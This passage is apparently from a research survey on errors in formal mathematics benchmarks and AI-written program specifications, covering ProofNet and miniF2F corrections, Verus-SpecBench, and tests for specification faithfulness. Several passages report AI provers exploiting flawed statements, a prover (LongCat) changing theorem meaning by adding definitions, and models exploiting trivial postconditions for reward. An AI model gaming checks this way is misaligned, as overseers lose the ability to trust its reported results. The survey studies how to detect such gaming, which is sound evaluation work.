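*Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) describes an earlier correction of ProofNet that combined manual review with automatic searches for counterexamples and contradictory hypotheses. Three rounds found mistakes in 118 of the 371 entries. *Ground False* (2026) judged 204 of 367 ProofNet statements unfaithful, including 104 that were false. It used provability checks in Lean, a language model's judgments and human review. The two audits may have used different standards for what counts as a mistake, and whether a translation is unfaithful is partly a matter of judgment, more so than whether a statement is false.

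If 104 of 367 statements are false, no prover can prove more than 263 of them, or 72%. The automatic checkers of Ammanamanchi and colleagues found only five counterexamples in the original ProofNet, so such checkers probably miss most false statements in advanced mathematics. They work best where trying a few numbers is enough to show that a statement is false.

*Ground False* applied the same method to six other benchmarks and judged between 4.8% and 60.0% of the statements in each to be unfaithful. It attributes the range mainly to how carefully people had prepared each benchmark. An error rate measured on one benchmark is therefore a poor estimate of the rate on another.

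### Translating problems and then proving them

A system that enters a mathematics competition has to translate each problem into a formal statement before it can write a formal proof. Ospanov and colleagues tested translation and proof together. An autoformalizer had up to 128 attempts to translate each informal problem, and a prover had up to 32 attempts to prove the resulting statement. Experts then compared the proved theorem with the original problem.

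They scored the results in two ways. One gave credit for every proof that Lean accepted. The other, which they call the Olympiad setting, gave no credit if the theorem was an oversimplified version of the problem. The table shows the test set results for the strongest combination, Kimina Autoformalizer with the prover Goedel-V2.

| Version of miniF2F | Credit for every accepted proof | Olympiad setting |
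|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.5% | 49.2% |
| v2s (answers given) | 74.2% | 69.7% |
| v2c (closer to the competitions) | 65.6% | 61.5% |

The abstract reports an improvement from 40% to 70%, but in the detailed results, the combination that reached about 70% started at 49.2%. The 40% appears to be the starting point of another prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which rose from 40.2% to 60.2%.

Over a third of the accepted proofs on the original benchmark were for oversimplified problems, compared with about 6% on v2s. The prover proved slightly fewer theorems after the corrections, but far more of them matched the problems.

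Clearer informal statements explain some of this. One original problem defined a number as an infinite nested square root ending in dots, and both Kimina and Herald failed to translate it. Kimina succeeded after Ospanov and colleagues rewrote the problem using an explicit sequence with a limit.

Part of the rise comes from a change in the task, though. When the original informal statement omitted the answer, a translation that supplied it could lose credit for making the problem easier. The language model o4-mini, for example, solved a 1960 IMO problem while translating it and included the answer in its translation. In v2s, the informal statement already contains the answer, so a translation that includes it is faithful. The result on v2c, which withholds many answers, is a better guide to how such a system would do in a competition.

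### Inflated and deflated scores

Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested the effect of errors by correcting 20 problems with mechanically proven faults. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of the original versions. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover solved three and Kimina-Prover solved two, which shows that faulty statements can hide a small amount of ability. The test can't show how often errors lower scores overall, because all 20 original statements were unprovable and neither prover could have legitimately solved any of them.

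They also report, without giving figures, that provers did worse on ProofNet after weakened statements were corrected, which suggests that those errors had raised scores.

Ospanov and colleagues ran five provers directly on the formal statements, with 32 attempts per problem. The table combines their results for the test and validation sets. No prover could have solved any of the 16 unprovable statements before they were corrected.

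| Prover | Excessively simplified problems, original (of 81) | The same problems in v2s | Formerly unprovable problems in v2s (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 47 | 17 | 5 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 59 | 22 | 5 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 61 | 41 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 66 | 44 | 6 |
| Goedel-V2 | 73 | 55 | 9 |

After the corrections, every prover lost more problems in the first group than it gained in the second. On the whole test set, Goedel-V2 fell from 82.0% to 74.2%. A benchmark's total score can therefore hide two large errors that partly cancel. The simplified statements also made the gap between provers look smaller. Goedel-V2 solved 14 more of the 81 problems than Goedel-Prover-SFT before the corrections and 33 more afterwards.

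Provers can score lower on a corrected statement even when the original was not logically weaker. One problem in the excessively simplified group is to find the distance between the two points where y = x² meets x + y = 1. The original Lean version gives the points coordinates (a, b) and (c, d), states the equations they satisfy, and applies the distance formula. The new version describes two sets in Euclidean space and their intersection. Both use the same mathematics to get √10, but the new version requires a prover to work with more of Mathlib.

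A change in notation alone can have a similar effect. In the 2021 AMC problem about logarithms, the original wrote log₂ 80 as a quotient of natural logarithms, while v2s uses a function for logarithms with a given base. The two expressions are equal, but three provers failed on the new version. Some of the decline in the table therefore comes from unfamiliar notation, so the original errors inflated scores by less than the full decline.

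Errors in a reference translation also affect autoformalization scores. If a test compares a model's translation with an incorrect reference, a correct translation fails and one with the same mistake passes. *Ground False* finds that this narrows the score differences between models, because strong translators can't reach the top of the scale and weak ones sometimes match an incorrect reference by chance.

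### Proofs that depended on the error

A fall in the pass rate suggests that the old statements were easier, but somebody has to examine the proofs to show that any particular one exploited an error. The accepted CombiBench proof clearly exploited one, since it never deals with the actual problem. During the earlier correction of ProofNet, reviewers read proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 to find flaws that their manual review had missed. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* doesn't report how many of the 118 mistakes were found this way.

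Erdős Problem 124, posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, is a case from research mathematics. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that Aristotle, an AI system built by Harmonic, worked without human help and proved a weaker formulation than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the misformalization until the system produced a trivial proof. The proof was valid, but it left the intended problem open.

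Proofs of two different answers to the same question are especially strong evidence of an error. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) tested formal statements of problems that have a unique answer. Two provers tried to prove each statement with the correct answer and with seven wrong ones. If at least two answers were proved, the statement allowed more than one answer. The AMC statement "at most 112" would fail this test if 113 were one of the wrong answers.

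For statements from open-weight autoformalizers, at least one answer passed for 46% and two or more passed for 5.4%. So about 12% of the statements that a prover could prove with one answer could also be proved with another. When GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, wrote the statements, the test flagged 1.8% of the problems. Across all the experiments, it flagged 225 statements, and both of the paper's judges considered 187 unfaithful. They initially called 17 faithful, but changed their verdicts when told that two answers had passed. These figures are minimums, since a statement can be wrong and still allow only one answer, and a prover may fail to find the second proof.

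Weak translations can account for a large share of accepted proofs. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) examined 314 autoformalized statements that a prover had proved. Automatic classification labeled 73.6% of them true and nontrivial, but the paper estimates that only about 43% were faithful. In one problem with the answer 129, the formal statement was that some number n is greater than 125 and equal to 129. This is true, but it contains none of the problem's conditions and would also be true with 130 in place of 129. The 43% estimate depends on one person's review of 45 examples, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

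Faulty statements are different from bugs in Lean. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, three of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's claimed solutions, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench, relied on a bug in the `apply?` tactic. Lean reported no error even though its kernel had never checked the theorems. Those proofs were invalid whether or not the statements were correct, whereas a proof of a misformalized statement can be valid.

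### What training on faulty statements does

A prover wastes its attempts on a false statement because no valid proof exists to earn a reward. If every attempt fails, methods that compare attempts with each other provide no training signal. But a prover can earn rewards on a vacuous statement by deriving a contradiction from its hypotheses and ignoring the conclusion, so Xin and colleagues used hypothesis rejection to remove such statements from DeepSeek-Prover's training data.

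Training a prover on a true statement that doesn't match the original problem may do little harm, because the proof is still correct and can teach a useful technique. Training can therefore tolerate more translation errors of this kind than a benchmark can. The main risk is that weak statements fill the training data with problems that are easier than intended.

The same mistakes are more serious for an autoformalizer because it learns how informal statements correspond to formal ones. If its training examples often omit the equality case of an inequality, or state only an upper bound when the problem asks for a maximum, it may learn to do the same. Ospanov and colleagues warn that misaligned examples can reduce accuracy, though they did not run a training experiment to measure this.

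Their tests show a possible sign of this effect. When each translator produced only one translation per problem, Kimina's accuracy fell from 88.1% on the original miniF2F to 79.5% on v2s, and Herald's fell from 55.3% to 51.6%. The accuracy of o4-mini, a general-purpose model that could retry when Lean rejected its output, rose from 46.3% to 51.6%. Ospanov and colleagues suggest that the specialized translators had seen miniF2F during training. If so, they may have partly memorized its translations, including the faulty ones. The new informal statements may instead have been harder for these models to translate.

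AlphaProof tried to disprove statements as well as prove them, because its set of 80 million was too large to rely on people to remove the false ones. The supplement to *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a "disprove rate" of 50% for the main training run.

A single counterexample disproves a general statement. The number 2 disproves the faulty statement about M and N because it belongs to M but not to Lean's version of N. A disproof is itself a Lean proof, so the system can learn from it even though the translation was wrong.

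The training settings also limited the effort that went into statements AlphaProof had already settled. Statements classed as interesting had a weight of 1, undecided ones 0.1, fully proved ones 0.001 and disproved ones 0, so a false statement dropped out once AlphaProof had disproved it.

The system searched longer each time it failed to settle a statement. The first attempt used 250 search simulations, and the number grew by 17% after each failure, up to a limit of 16,000. A statement would reach the limit after 27 failures, when each attempt would use 64 times as many simulations as the first. If the system never tried disproof, every false statement would stay undecided and could keep using that many simulations per attempt.

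Trying to disprove statements can also waste attempts. If the system chooses at random between proving and disproving, half of its attempts cannot succeed, no matter how many of the statements are false. The method makes most sense when false statements are common or disproofs are easy to find.

It also does nothing about weak or vacuous statements. A weak statement may be true, in which case no disproof exists. A vacuous statement is always true, so the system could prove it and learn from the proof.

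Allowing disproofs could also make benchmarks more robust. In a 2024 discussion with Poiroux about errors in ProofNet, Rute suggested that the task should probably have been to prove or disprove each theorem. A prover could then get credit for recognizing a false statement, as in the OEIS Open benchmark. The score would better measure formal reasoning, but disproving a bad translation would still give no information about the original exercise.

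### Finding an error and looking for one

A prover can succeed because of a faulty statement without trying to cheat, since ordinary proof methods can exploit errors by accident. Lean's `linarith` tactic, which handles linear inequalities, assumes that the conclusion is false and searches for a contradiction. If the hypotheses already contradict each other, the tactic may succeed without using the conclusion at all, even if the prover that called it has not detected the problem.

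The LongCat prover, by contrast, changed the meaning of its theorems by adding definitions and instances to the file. A prover that receives only a weak formal statement and proves it exactly as given has done what the task required, as did the model that returned the empty list in LC0033.

Evidence that a prover seeks errors would have to come from its choices. Researchers could give it an informal problem with a faithful and a faulty translation, and see which one it chooses to prove. They could also track whether training on vacuous statements makes it search for contradictions more often in faithful ones. A rising pass rate on a faulty benchmark isn't enough, because the prover could just be getting better at proving theorems in general.

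*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) studied models that had more freedom because they wrote both the formalization and the proof for logical reasoning problems. It examined 124 cases in which Lean accepted the proof but the model's answer disagreed with the dataset's. A language model judged the formalization faithful in 95 of them. If those judgments were right, most of the disagreements had causes other than unfaithful formalization, and the paper traces some to faults in the dataset.

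The wording of the prompt may affect how faithfully a model formalizes a problem. In the paper's "nudged" condition, 17 of 49 errors involved an unfaithful formalization, compared with 12 of 75 in the other two conditions combined. The numbers are small and cover only cases in which the model gave a wrong answer. They are consistent with pressure towards a particular answer making a model more likely to distort the formal statement, but they don't establish that it did so deliberately.

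## How well AI systems write specifications themselves

Software usually starts from a request in ordinary language. Somebody has to turn the request into a precondition and a postcondition before a verifier can check anything.

Some errors in a specification would help an AI system that also writes the program and the proof. The system has less to prove if the precondition is too narrow or the postcondition is too loose. The opposite errors make its task harder, and perhaps impossible. A system can make either kind of error by accident, so you can't tell what caused an error from its direction alone.

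### Judging a specification by its verdicts

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Verus-SpecBench, a benchmark of 581 problems from the programming competition site Codeforces. An agent reads each problem in natural language and writes a precondition and a postcondition in Verus, but no program. It can run Verus, read documentation and test its specification on three sample cases. It has 75 minutes and a budget of $2.50 per problem.

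The benchmark tests each specification on concrete cases whose correct verdicts are known, so it needs neither a human judge nor a reference specification. The specification must accept valid inputs and correct outputs, and reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Codeforces' official tests supply many of the cases to accept. Most of the cases to reject come from "hacks", in which one competitor proposes an input meant to break another's solution. If Codeforces rules the input invalid, the precondition should reject it. If the input is valid and the attacked program gives a wrong answer, the postcondition should reject that answer. On average, a problem has 158 cases to accept and 76 to reject.

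A Verus specification is a logical formula that normally can't run. For each case, the evaluator first uses Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts the case or that it rejects the case. If both attempts fail, the evaluator compiles the specification into ordinary Rust code and runs it on the case. A specification passes only if it correctly accepts or rejects every case.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. Three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their specifications did not compile. These scores are upper bounds on faithfulness, since a faulty specification can pass if no case exposes the fault.

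The table illustrates the four possible errors with the paper's example of finding the first position of a number in a sorted array, or returning −1 if the number is absent. The last two columns give the average share of benchmark cases of each type that the models' specifications classified correctly.

| Error | Example | Effect on the specification | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
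| Precondition rejects valid inputs | Excludes arrays with repeated numbers | Weaker | 92.6% | 91.0% |
| Precondition accepts invalid inputs | Allows unsorted arrays | Stronger | 90.9% | 82.6% |
| Postcondition rejects correct outputs | Does not allow −1 | Stronger | 89.2% | 87.8% |
| Postcondition accepts wrong outputs | Allows any position of the number | Weaker | 89.1% | 76.6% |

Agarwal and colleagues call a precondition "weak" if it accepts too much, although such a precondition makes the whole specification stronger.

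The reported results don't separate faulty specifications that were too weak from those that were too strong, but they do allow a related breakdown. Of GPT-5.3-Codex's 245 failed specifications, 109 accepted everything they should have but also something they should have rejected. Another 82 compiled but failed at least one acceptance test, and 54 did not compile. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, only 27 of 129 failures were in the first group. That group includes both weak and strong specifications, because a postcondition that accepts too much makes a specification too weak, while a precondition that accepts too much makes it too strong.

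### What the errors looked like

In one problem, a program must split the integers in a range into pairs whose members share no divisor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's postcondition only ruled out pairs of two even numbers. For the range from 3 to 6, the postcondition accepted (4, 5) and (3, 6), although 3 and 6 are both divisible by 3. A verifier could therefore have certified a program that gives this wrong answer.

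Another problem asks for four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible value of P²/S, where P is the perimeter and S is the area. GPT-5.3-Codex defined a function that compares two rectangles by this measure, but its postcondition never used the function, so it accepted any rectangle the sticks could form. The specification from the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 required only two pairs of equal lengths, so it accepted a rectangle with sides 12 and 1 when the sticks had lengths 1, 1, 10,000 and 10,000.

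Other errors would have made the program harder or impossible to verify. In one problem, the input is a list of n rectangles, and the task is to find a point that lies in at least n − 1 of them. The problem guarantees that such a point exists. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex both left this guarantee out of their preconditions, so these allowed inputs that no program can solve, such as three rectangles that don't overlap at all.

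Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote a postcondition that was too strict. The problem was to count the integer points covered by a set of circles, and the postcondition computed the count by building, sorting and merging intervals. It rejected the correct answer of 13 for a set of five identical circles of radius 2. Claude Opus 4.6 passed every test on this problem with a simpler method that counts the points in each column.

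Gemini's postcondition was essentially another program for solving the problem, so it could have bugs too. If the model had used the same faulty method in its program, the proof could have succeeded.

Many of the failures don't seem to come from misunderstanding the problem. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that had only one correct output for each input and for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification. When asked for a Python program, the model solved 153 of them, or 82%.

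Its results also varied from run to run. In three runs on the whole benchmark, it wrote a passing specification at least once for 439 problems, but all three times for only 202 of them.

When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications, it often recognized its errors. It flagged 142 of the 191 specifications that compiled but failed the tests, and wrongly flagged 26 of the 336 that passed. But it approved 49 that failed the tests, so a model's approval of its own work is weak evidence that a specification is faithful.

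Writing the specification may not be the hardest part of producing verified code. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) describes a benchmark of 946 competition problems that also tests specifications on cases they should accept and cases they should reject. The paper identifies proof generation as the bottleneck, with a success rate of 13.95% when the specification and code are given.

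### Why another study reports much lower scores

*How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well six models write Rocq specifications for the 164 problems in HumanEval, which are mostly easier than competition problems. The models received a description and a working Python program for each problem, and the best score was only 28.05%.

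Yang and colleagues also tested each specification on concrete input-output pairs. A specification counted as accepting a pair only if Gemini 3 Pro Preview could prove in Rocq, within three attempts, that it did. Each specification had to accept all the correct pairs, about 756 per problem. They also made ten wrong pairs per problem by introducing bugs into the Python programs, and a specification failed as too permissive if Gemini could prove that it accepted any of them.

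With this method, the score depends heavily on the prover, because a failed proof may mean that the specification is wrong or only that Gemini couldn't find the proof. If each proof independently had a 99.9% chance of success, all 756 would succeed only 47% of the time. The proofs weren't independent, because Gemini reused its first proof for a problem as a template for the rest, but requiring every proof to succeed is still very demanding.

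Yang and colleagues also tested specifications that experts had written and reviewed. Only 50 of the 164 (30.49%) passed, compared with 46 (28.05%) of those written by Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best of the six models. The experts' specifications may contain mistakes, but it is very unlikely that 70% of them are wrong. So Gemini's pass rate doesn't reliably measure the share of its specifications that are correct.

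Of Gemini's 118 failed specifications, 36 did not compile and the other 82 failed on a correct pair. Those 82 could have been faulty or just hard to prove things about. None failed for being too permissive.

The six models wrote 107 specifications that passed on the correct pairs, and the wrong pairs eliminated none of them. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that specifications which pass many positive tests are usually precise. That may be true for simple problems, but ten wrong pairs might also have missed a subtle gap, or Gemini might have failed to prove that a specification accepts one of them.

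Giving the models a working program may also have helped. A model can translate the Python code into a Rocq function and require the output to equal that function's result. If the translation is right, the specification rejects every wrong output. One model did this for the four-term variant of the Fibonacci sequence, but Rocq rejected the translated function because it could not confirm that the function terminates. Users who have only described the task in words can't use this method, because there is no program to translate.

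The two studies therefore measure different things.

| | Agarwal and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 581 from Codeforces | 164 from HumanEval |
| Language | Verus | Rocq |
| Working program supplied | No | Yes |
| Feedback while writing the specification | Yes | No |
| How the evaluator decides a case | Verus proof or running the specification | Proof written by a language model |
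| Best score | 77.8% | 28.05% |
| Evidence of what score is attainable | At least one model passed on 86% or more of the problems | Expert specifications scored 30.49% |

Agarwal and colleagues' score better indicates how often a model can turn an exact description into a specification. It still depends on how well the model writes Verus, and the descriptions are unusually complete. Competition problems state the permitted inputs and required outputs because thousands of people have to solve the same task.

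### Properties that are true by construction

People who want to verify their own software often haven't decided which properties matter. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (Wayne, 2026) is a practitioner's account of what happens when they leave that decision to AI. Wayne works with clients on formal methods, particularly TLA+, a language for describing how a system may behave. A tool can then search the possible behaviours for one that violates a stated property.

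One of his examples is a project with an AI-written specification in Alloy, a similar language. It concerns when a computer may import a snapshot of data. Let U mean that the policy allows unsigned imports and S mean that the snapshot is signed. The specification defines permission to import as "U or S" and then checks two properties:

- If neither U nor S holds, the computer may not import the snapshot.
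- If S holds, the computer may import the snapshot.

Both follow immediately from the definition of "or", so at most they check that the author wrote the definition correctly. The file did not compile, so Wayne concludes that nobody had run it.

These properties aren't vacuous in the sense used earlier, because some policies forbid unsigned imports and some snapshots are unsigned. Replacing the conclusion of either property with "false" would make that property fail, so the usual vacuity test wouldn't flag either one.

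A more useful property would be that, under a strict policy, every imported snapshot has at least one signature. The Alloy specification violates this because it records whether a snapshot is signed and which signatures it has without connecting the two, so a snapshot marked as signed can have no signatures.

Wayne says that he sees this problem in almost every AI-written specification. The models write obvious properties, such as ones that fail if somebody forgets to update a variable. They rarely write the subtle ones that catch errors caused by concurrency or by events several steps apart. He and a client tried to get Claude to write a good liveness property, which says that something must eventually happen, but couldn't.

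He also cites a more substantial property that an expert produced with AI. It requires that a read never return an older version of some data than one already committed. The expert's system already had a complete specification in another language, so his skill may not be the only reason for the better result.

One reader replied that AI might make the work harder, because reviewing software is harder than writing it. Another had found Martin Kleppmann's article on AI and formal verification promising, but thought the matter less clear-cut after reading Wayne's post.

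Wayne doesn't count specifications or compare models, and he warned in March 2026 that his account might soon be out of date. Some experimental evidence supports his impression, though it comes from older and smaller models. In *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications*, Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen (2026) asked models to insert assertions, which are conditions that a program checks as it runs, into correct programs. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's assertions scored 0.63 for holding on correct runs, but only 0.26 for detecting deliberately introduced bugs. A typical weak assertion was that a list's length is at least zero. Training on assertions selected for catching bugs improved the models' scores, so weak assertions are at least partly a result of how models are trained.

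### Rules drafted from a policy document

Amazon Web Services sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, in which a language model writes formal rules for checking another model's answers. According to its documentation, the service starts from a policy document, such as a company's rules on leave. A language model extracts variables and logical rules from the document, and the customer can review and edit them. When a chatbot later answers a question, a language model translates the exchange into premises and claims, and a solver compares the claims with the rules.

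Let R be the rules, A the premises and C the claims. The main results are roughly:

- valid: C follows from R and A
- invalid: C contradicts R and A
- satisfiable: R and A leave open whether C is true
- impossible: R and A contradict each other, or the rules themselves conflict

The last result prevents a contradiction from passing as a proof, and the service can list the rules involved.

Some conflicts appear only for particular questions. For example, one rule might give parental leave to all full-time employees while another denies it to anyone in their first year. These rules conflict only when a question involves a full-time employee in their first year.

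The solver can't detect a wrong rule that is consistent with the others. If the document requires at least 12 months of employment and the model writes "more than 12 months", the service will give the wrong result for an employee with exactly 12 months. It will also give a wrong result if the model translates the question or answer incorrectly, even when the rules are right. The customer has to find these errors by reviewing the rules and testing them on examples with known answers.

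### Lean statements in OpenAI's mathematics release

The question of who checks the translation also arises for the mathematics that OpenAI published on October 6, 2026. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the 722 manuscripts came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems and form 372 families of related results. Many of the proofs have Lean versions, and Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have been formalized. It counts 719 manuscripts because OpenAI withdrew three on October 7 after a sign error was discovered.

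None of the news reports cited here says who wrote the formal statements or whether a mathematician compared them with the manuscripts. OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about the release, but the group has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the group had urged AI companies to disclose details such as the model, the prompts and the computing power used. The details listed do not include who wrote or reviewed the formal statements.

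*OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that Astra did the formalizing itself for an earlier release of the model's results. OpenAI may have worked differently in October.

How much review a statement needs depends on the theorem. One of the October manuscripts claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros whose real part exceeds 7/8. With the definition of the zeta function in Lean's mathematical library, that claim fits on one line:

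```lean
∀ s : ℂ, 7 / 8 < s.re → riemannZeta s ≠ 0
```

A mathematician who knows Lean could check this statement in minutes, however long the proof is. A theorem that depends on newly written definitions would take longer, because those definitions need checking too.

### Honest errors and convenient ones

An error in a specification can be both honest and convenient. It is honest if the model was trying to state what the request means, and convenient if it makes the model's later work easier to pass. For example, a model that accidentally leaves out the requirement that a rectangle be the best one has less to prove afterwards. To show that the convenience caused the error, researchers would have to vary how much the model gains from it and see whether the error becomes more common as the gain increases.

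None of these studies did this. Agarwal and colleagues come closest, because their four groups of test cases distinguish errors that would make a later proof easier from errors that would make it harder, and they found both kinds. The agents did not have to write a program or a proof, so a weak specification could not save them later work. This suggests that current models make many specification errors even without that incentive.

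The agents did have a different incentive to write specifications that accept too much. The specification should have accepted all three sample cases they could see, so a precondition and a postcondition that were always true would have passed. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on cases its specifications should have rejected, which fits this explanation. But those cases came mainly from hacks and may have been harder. The instructions also required the specification to reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Showing some agents a few cases to reject would help separate these explanations.

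Yang and colleagues' method can't distinguish honest errors from convenient ones. When a specification compiled but failed, the cause could be a bad specification or a failed proof, and the method found no overly permissive specifications. Wayne's Alloy example is more informative, though it is a single case. Nobody ran the file, so passing a check can't be why its author chose trivial properties. The model may still have learned to write such properties during training.

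A system whose reward depends on a proof has an incentive to write specifications that are easy to prove, as with the Dafny models that learned to exploit trivial postconditions. Errors can make proofs easier even without such a reward. In the translate-then-prove experiment on the original miniF2F, over a third of the accepted proofs were for oversimplified problems, but this doesn't show that the translator was trying to help the prover.

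Verus-SpecBench could be used to test whether a model weakens specifications to make its own task easier. Researchers could have the model write specifications for the same problems under two conditions. In one, the model would also have to write and verify a program for each specification, and in the other, a different system would do that work. If narrow preconditions and loose postconditions were more common in the first condition, but the opposite errors were not, that would be good evidence that it does.

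## Ways to test whether a formal statement means what was asked

No proof checker can prove that a formal statement matches a request in ordinary language, because the request isn't a formula. A test can still show that the two differ. Six tests are easiest to compare on one small case. Suppose somebody asks for a program that returns the maximum of a non-empty list, and an AI system writes this:

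```dafny
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
{
  m := a[0];
  for i := 0 to a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
  }
}
```

The program is correct and Dafny accepts it, but the postcondition is too weak. It requires the result to be at least every element, but not to be in the list. For [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] it accepts 5, and also 6 and 100. One more line repairs it, given a matching loop invariant:

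```dafny
  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && a[k] == m
```

A search for contradictory assumptions would find nothing wrong with the original, since every non-empty list satisfies the precondition.

### Known correct and incorrect outputs

One way to test a specification is to evaluate it on concrete inputs and outputs, as Verus-SpecBench does. The test needs wrong outputs as well as correct ones, because even a specification as weak as `ensures true` accepts every correct output.

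*SpecRL* generates wrong outputs by running a program and changing only its result. For a method almost identical to `Max`, its wrong outputs for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] are 3, 14 (the sum) and 100. The weak postcondition rejects 3 but accepts 14 and 100. A tester who tried only the smaller elements of the list would have missed this weakness, because the postcondition rejects 1, 3 and 4.

A mechanical rule for choosing wrong outputs avoids this dependence on the tester's imagination. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) replaces an integer output with values such as the two integers below it, the two above it, and 0. If the correct output is 5, the wrong ones are 3, 4, 6, 7 and 0, and the weak postcondition rejects three of the five.

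Misu and colleagues applied this method to specifications that six language models had written for existing Java methods. Of the specifications that passed the verifier, only 35.6% accepted most correct outputs and rejected most wrong ones, and 22.7% had no postcondition. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o and CodeLlama, are old. The automatic verdict matched that of two doctoral students on 67 of the 100 specifications they rated by hand, so the test is useful for screening specifications but is a poor substitute for human review.

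Changing the output can also penalize a correct specification, because the changed output may be correct too. For example, if a search may return any position where a number occurs, the change may replace one correct position with another.

Dafny permits a version of this test that needs no wrong outputs:

```dafny
var a := new int[] [3, 1, 4, 1, 5];
var m := Max(a);
assert m == 5;
```

Dafny checks the assertion using only the postcondition of `Max`. The weak postcondition implies only that m is at least 5, so the assertion fails even though the program would return 5. The assertion follows from the repaired postcondition, though Dafny may need a hint such as `assert a[4] == 5`.

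In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) used assertions like this on 110 Dafny programs. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 wrote the specifications, and 106 were logically equivalent to an expert's. In seven of Claude's earlier attempts, the program verified and only the assertions revealed a weak or missing postcondition. The four specifications that differed from the expert's had a precondition that was too permissive or a postcondition that was too strict. To catch these, the researchers added assertions that should fail. For example, if a number occurs at positions 0 and 3 and the request allows either, Dafny should be unable to prove that the search returns 0.

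The models could read the program and the original assertions while they wrote, so 106 out of 110 is weak evidence of how well they would do from a description alone.

### Deliberately broken programs

Mutation testing makes a small change to the program and checks whether the specification rejects the result. The table shows four changes to `Max`, assuming that each version has the loop invariants its proof needs.

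| Change | What the program returns | Weak postcondition | Repaired postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| `a[i] > m` becomes `a[i] < m` | The minimum | rejects | rejects |
| The loop stops one element early | Sometimes a smaller element | rejects | rejects |
| `a[i] > m` becomes `a[i] >= m` | The maximum | accepts | accepts |
| `m := a[0]` becomes `m := 0` | 0 if every element is negative | accepts | rejects |

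Only the last change, starting from 0, exposes the gap. Any program that returns an element of the list and meets the weak postcondition must return the maximum, so a change that affects only which element is returned cannot reveal the missing condition. A tool that altered only comparisons and loop bounds could therefore give the weak postcondition a perfect score. Programmers do make the mistake of starting from 0, and a program with that mistake would still meet this specification.

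The third change doesn't alter the program's behaviour, so no correct specification can reject it. Misu and colleagues show how such changes distort a mutation score with the example of a program that swaps the case of a letter. An exact postcondition scored 0.94 out of 1 because two of the 33 altered programs behaved exactly like the original. An empty specification scored 0.09, although it can't detect a wrong output. The scoring counted every failed verification as a detection, and the verifier sometimes failed on altered code for unrelated reasons. Running the altered program and checking its output against the specification avoids that error.

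*POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) requires a postcondition to reject every altered program, but describes this as a proxy for completeness. A language model drafted the reference postconditions after being shown the altered programs. A model with that information can write a postcondition that rejects those particular bugs and few others.

Mutation testing also treats the original program as correct. If the program and the specification share a misreading of the request, the specification can reject every altered version and still be wrong.

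### A proof of the negation

A third test is to try to prove the formal statement false. AlphaProof did this during training to discard bad translations. The test catches statements that are too strong. For example, if `Max` had the repaired postcondition but no precondition, the claim that every list has an acceptable result would be false, because the empty list has none.

The weak specification demands too little, and the program does meet it, so this test doesn't notice the gap.

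A tester can also try to refute a claim about the specification itself, such as the claim that each list has at most one acceptable result. The list [1] is a counterexample, because the weak postcondition accepts both 1 and 2. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes a search for a second accepted output that tries random values, then small changes to the expected output. This test works only when the request has a single correct answer.

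Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, built a system called AEGIS around proofs and refutations. It turns programming problems into Lean theorems in four steps:

1. A coding agent writes a solution in Rust.
2. A tool translates the solution into Lean, and tests confirm that both versions give the same outputs. Of 2,356 problems, 2,045 passed this stage.
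3. A specification agent reads the problem, the Lean program and some examples, and writes theorem statements about the program. It intends some to be true and others to be false, such as a claim with a missing precondition.
4. The system freezes each statement, and a separate prover tries to prove it or its negation. Lean checks the result.

A separate specification agent writes the statements and the system freezes them, so the prover can't switch to an easier theorem. If the prover refutes a statement that the specification agent meant to be true, that agent made a mistake somewhere.

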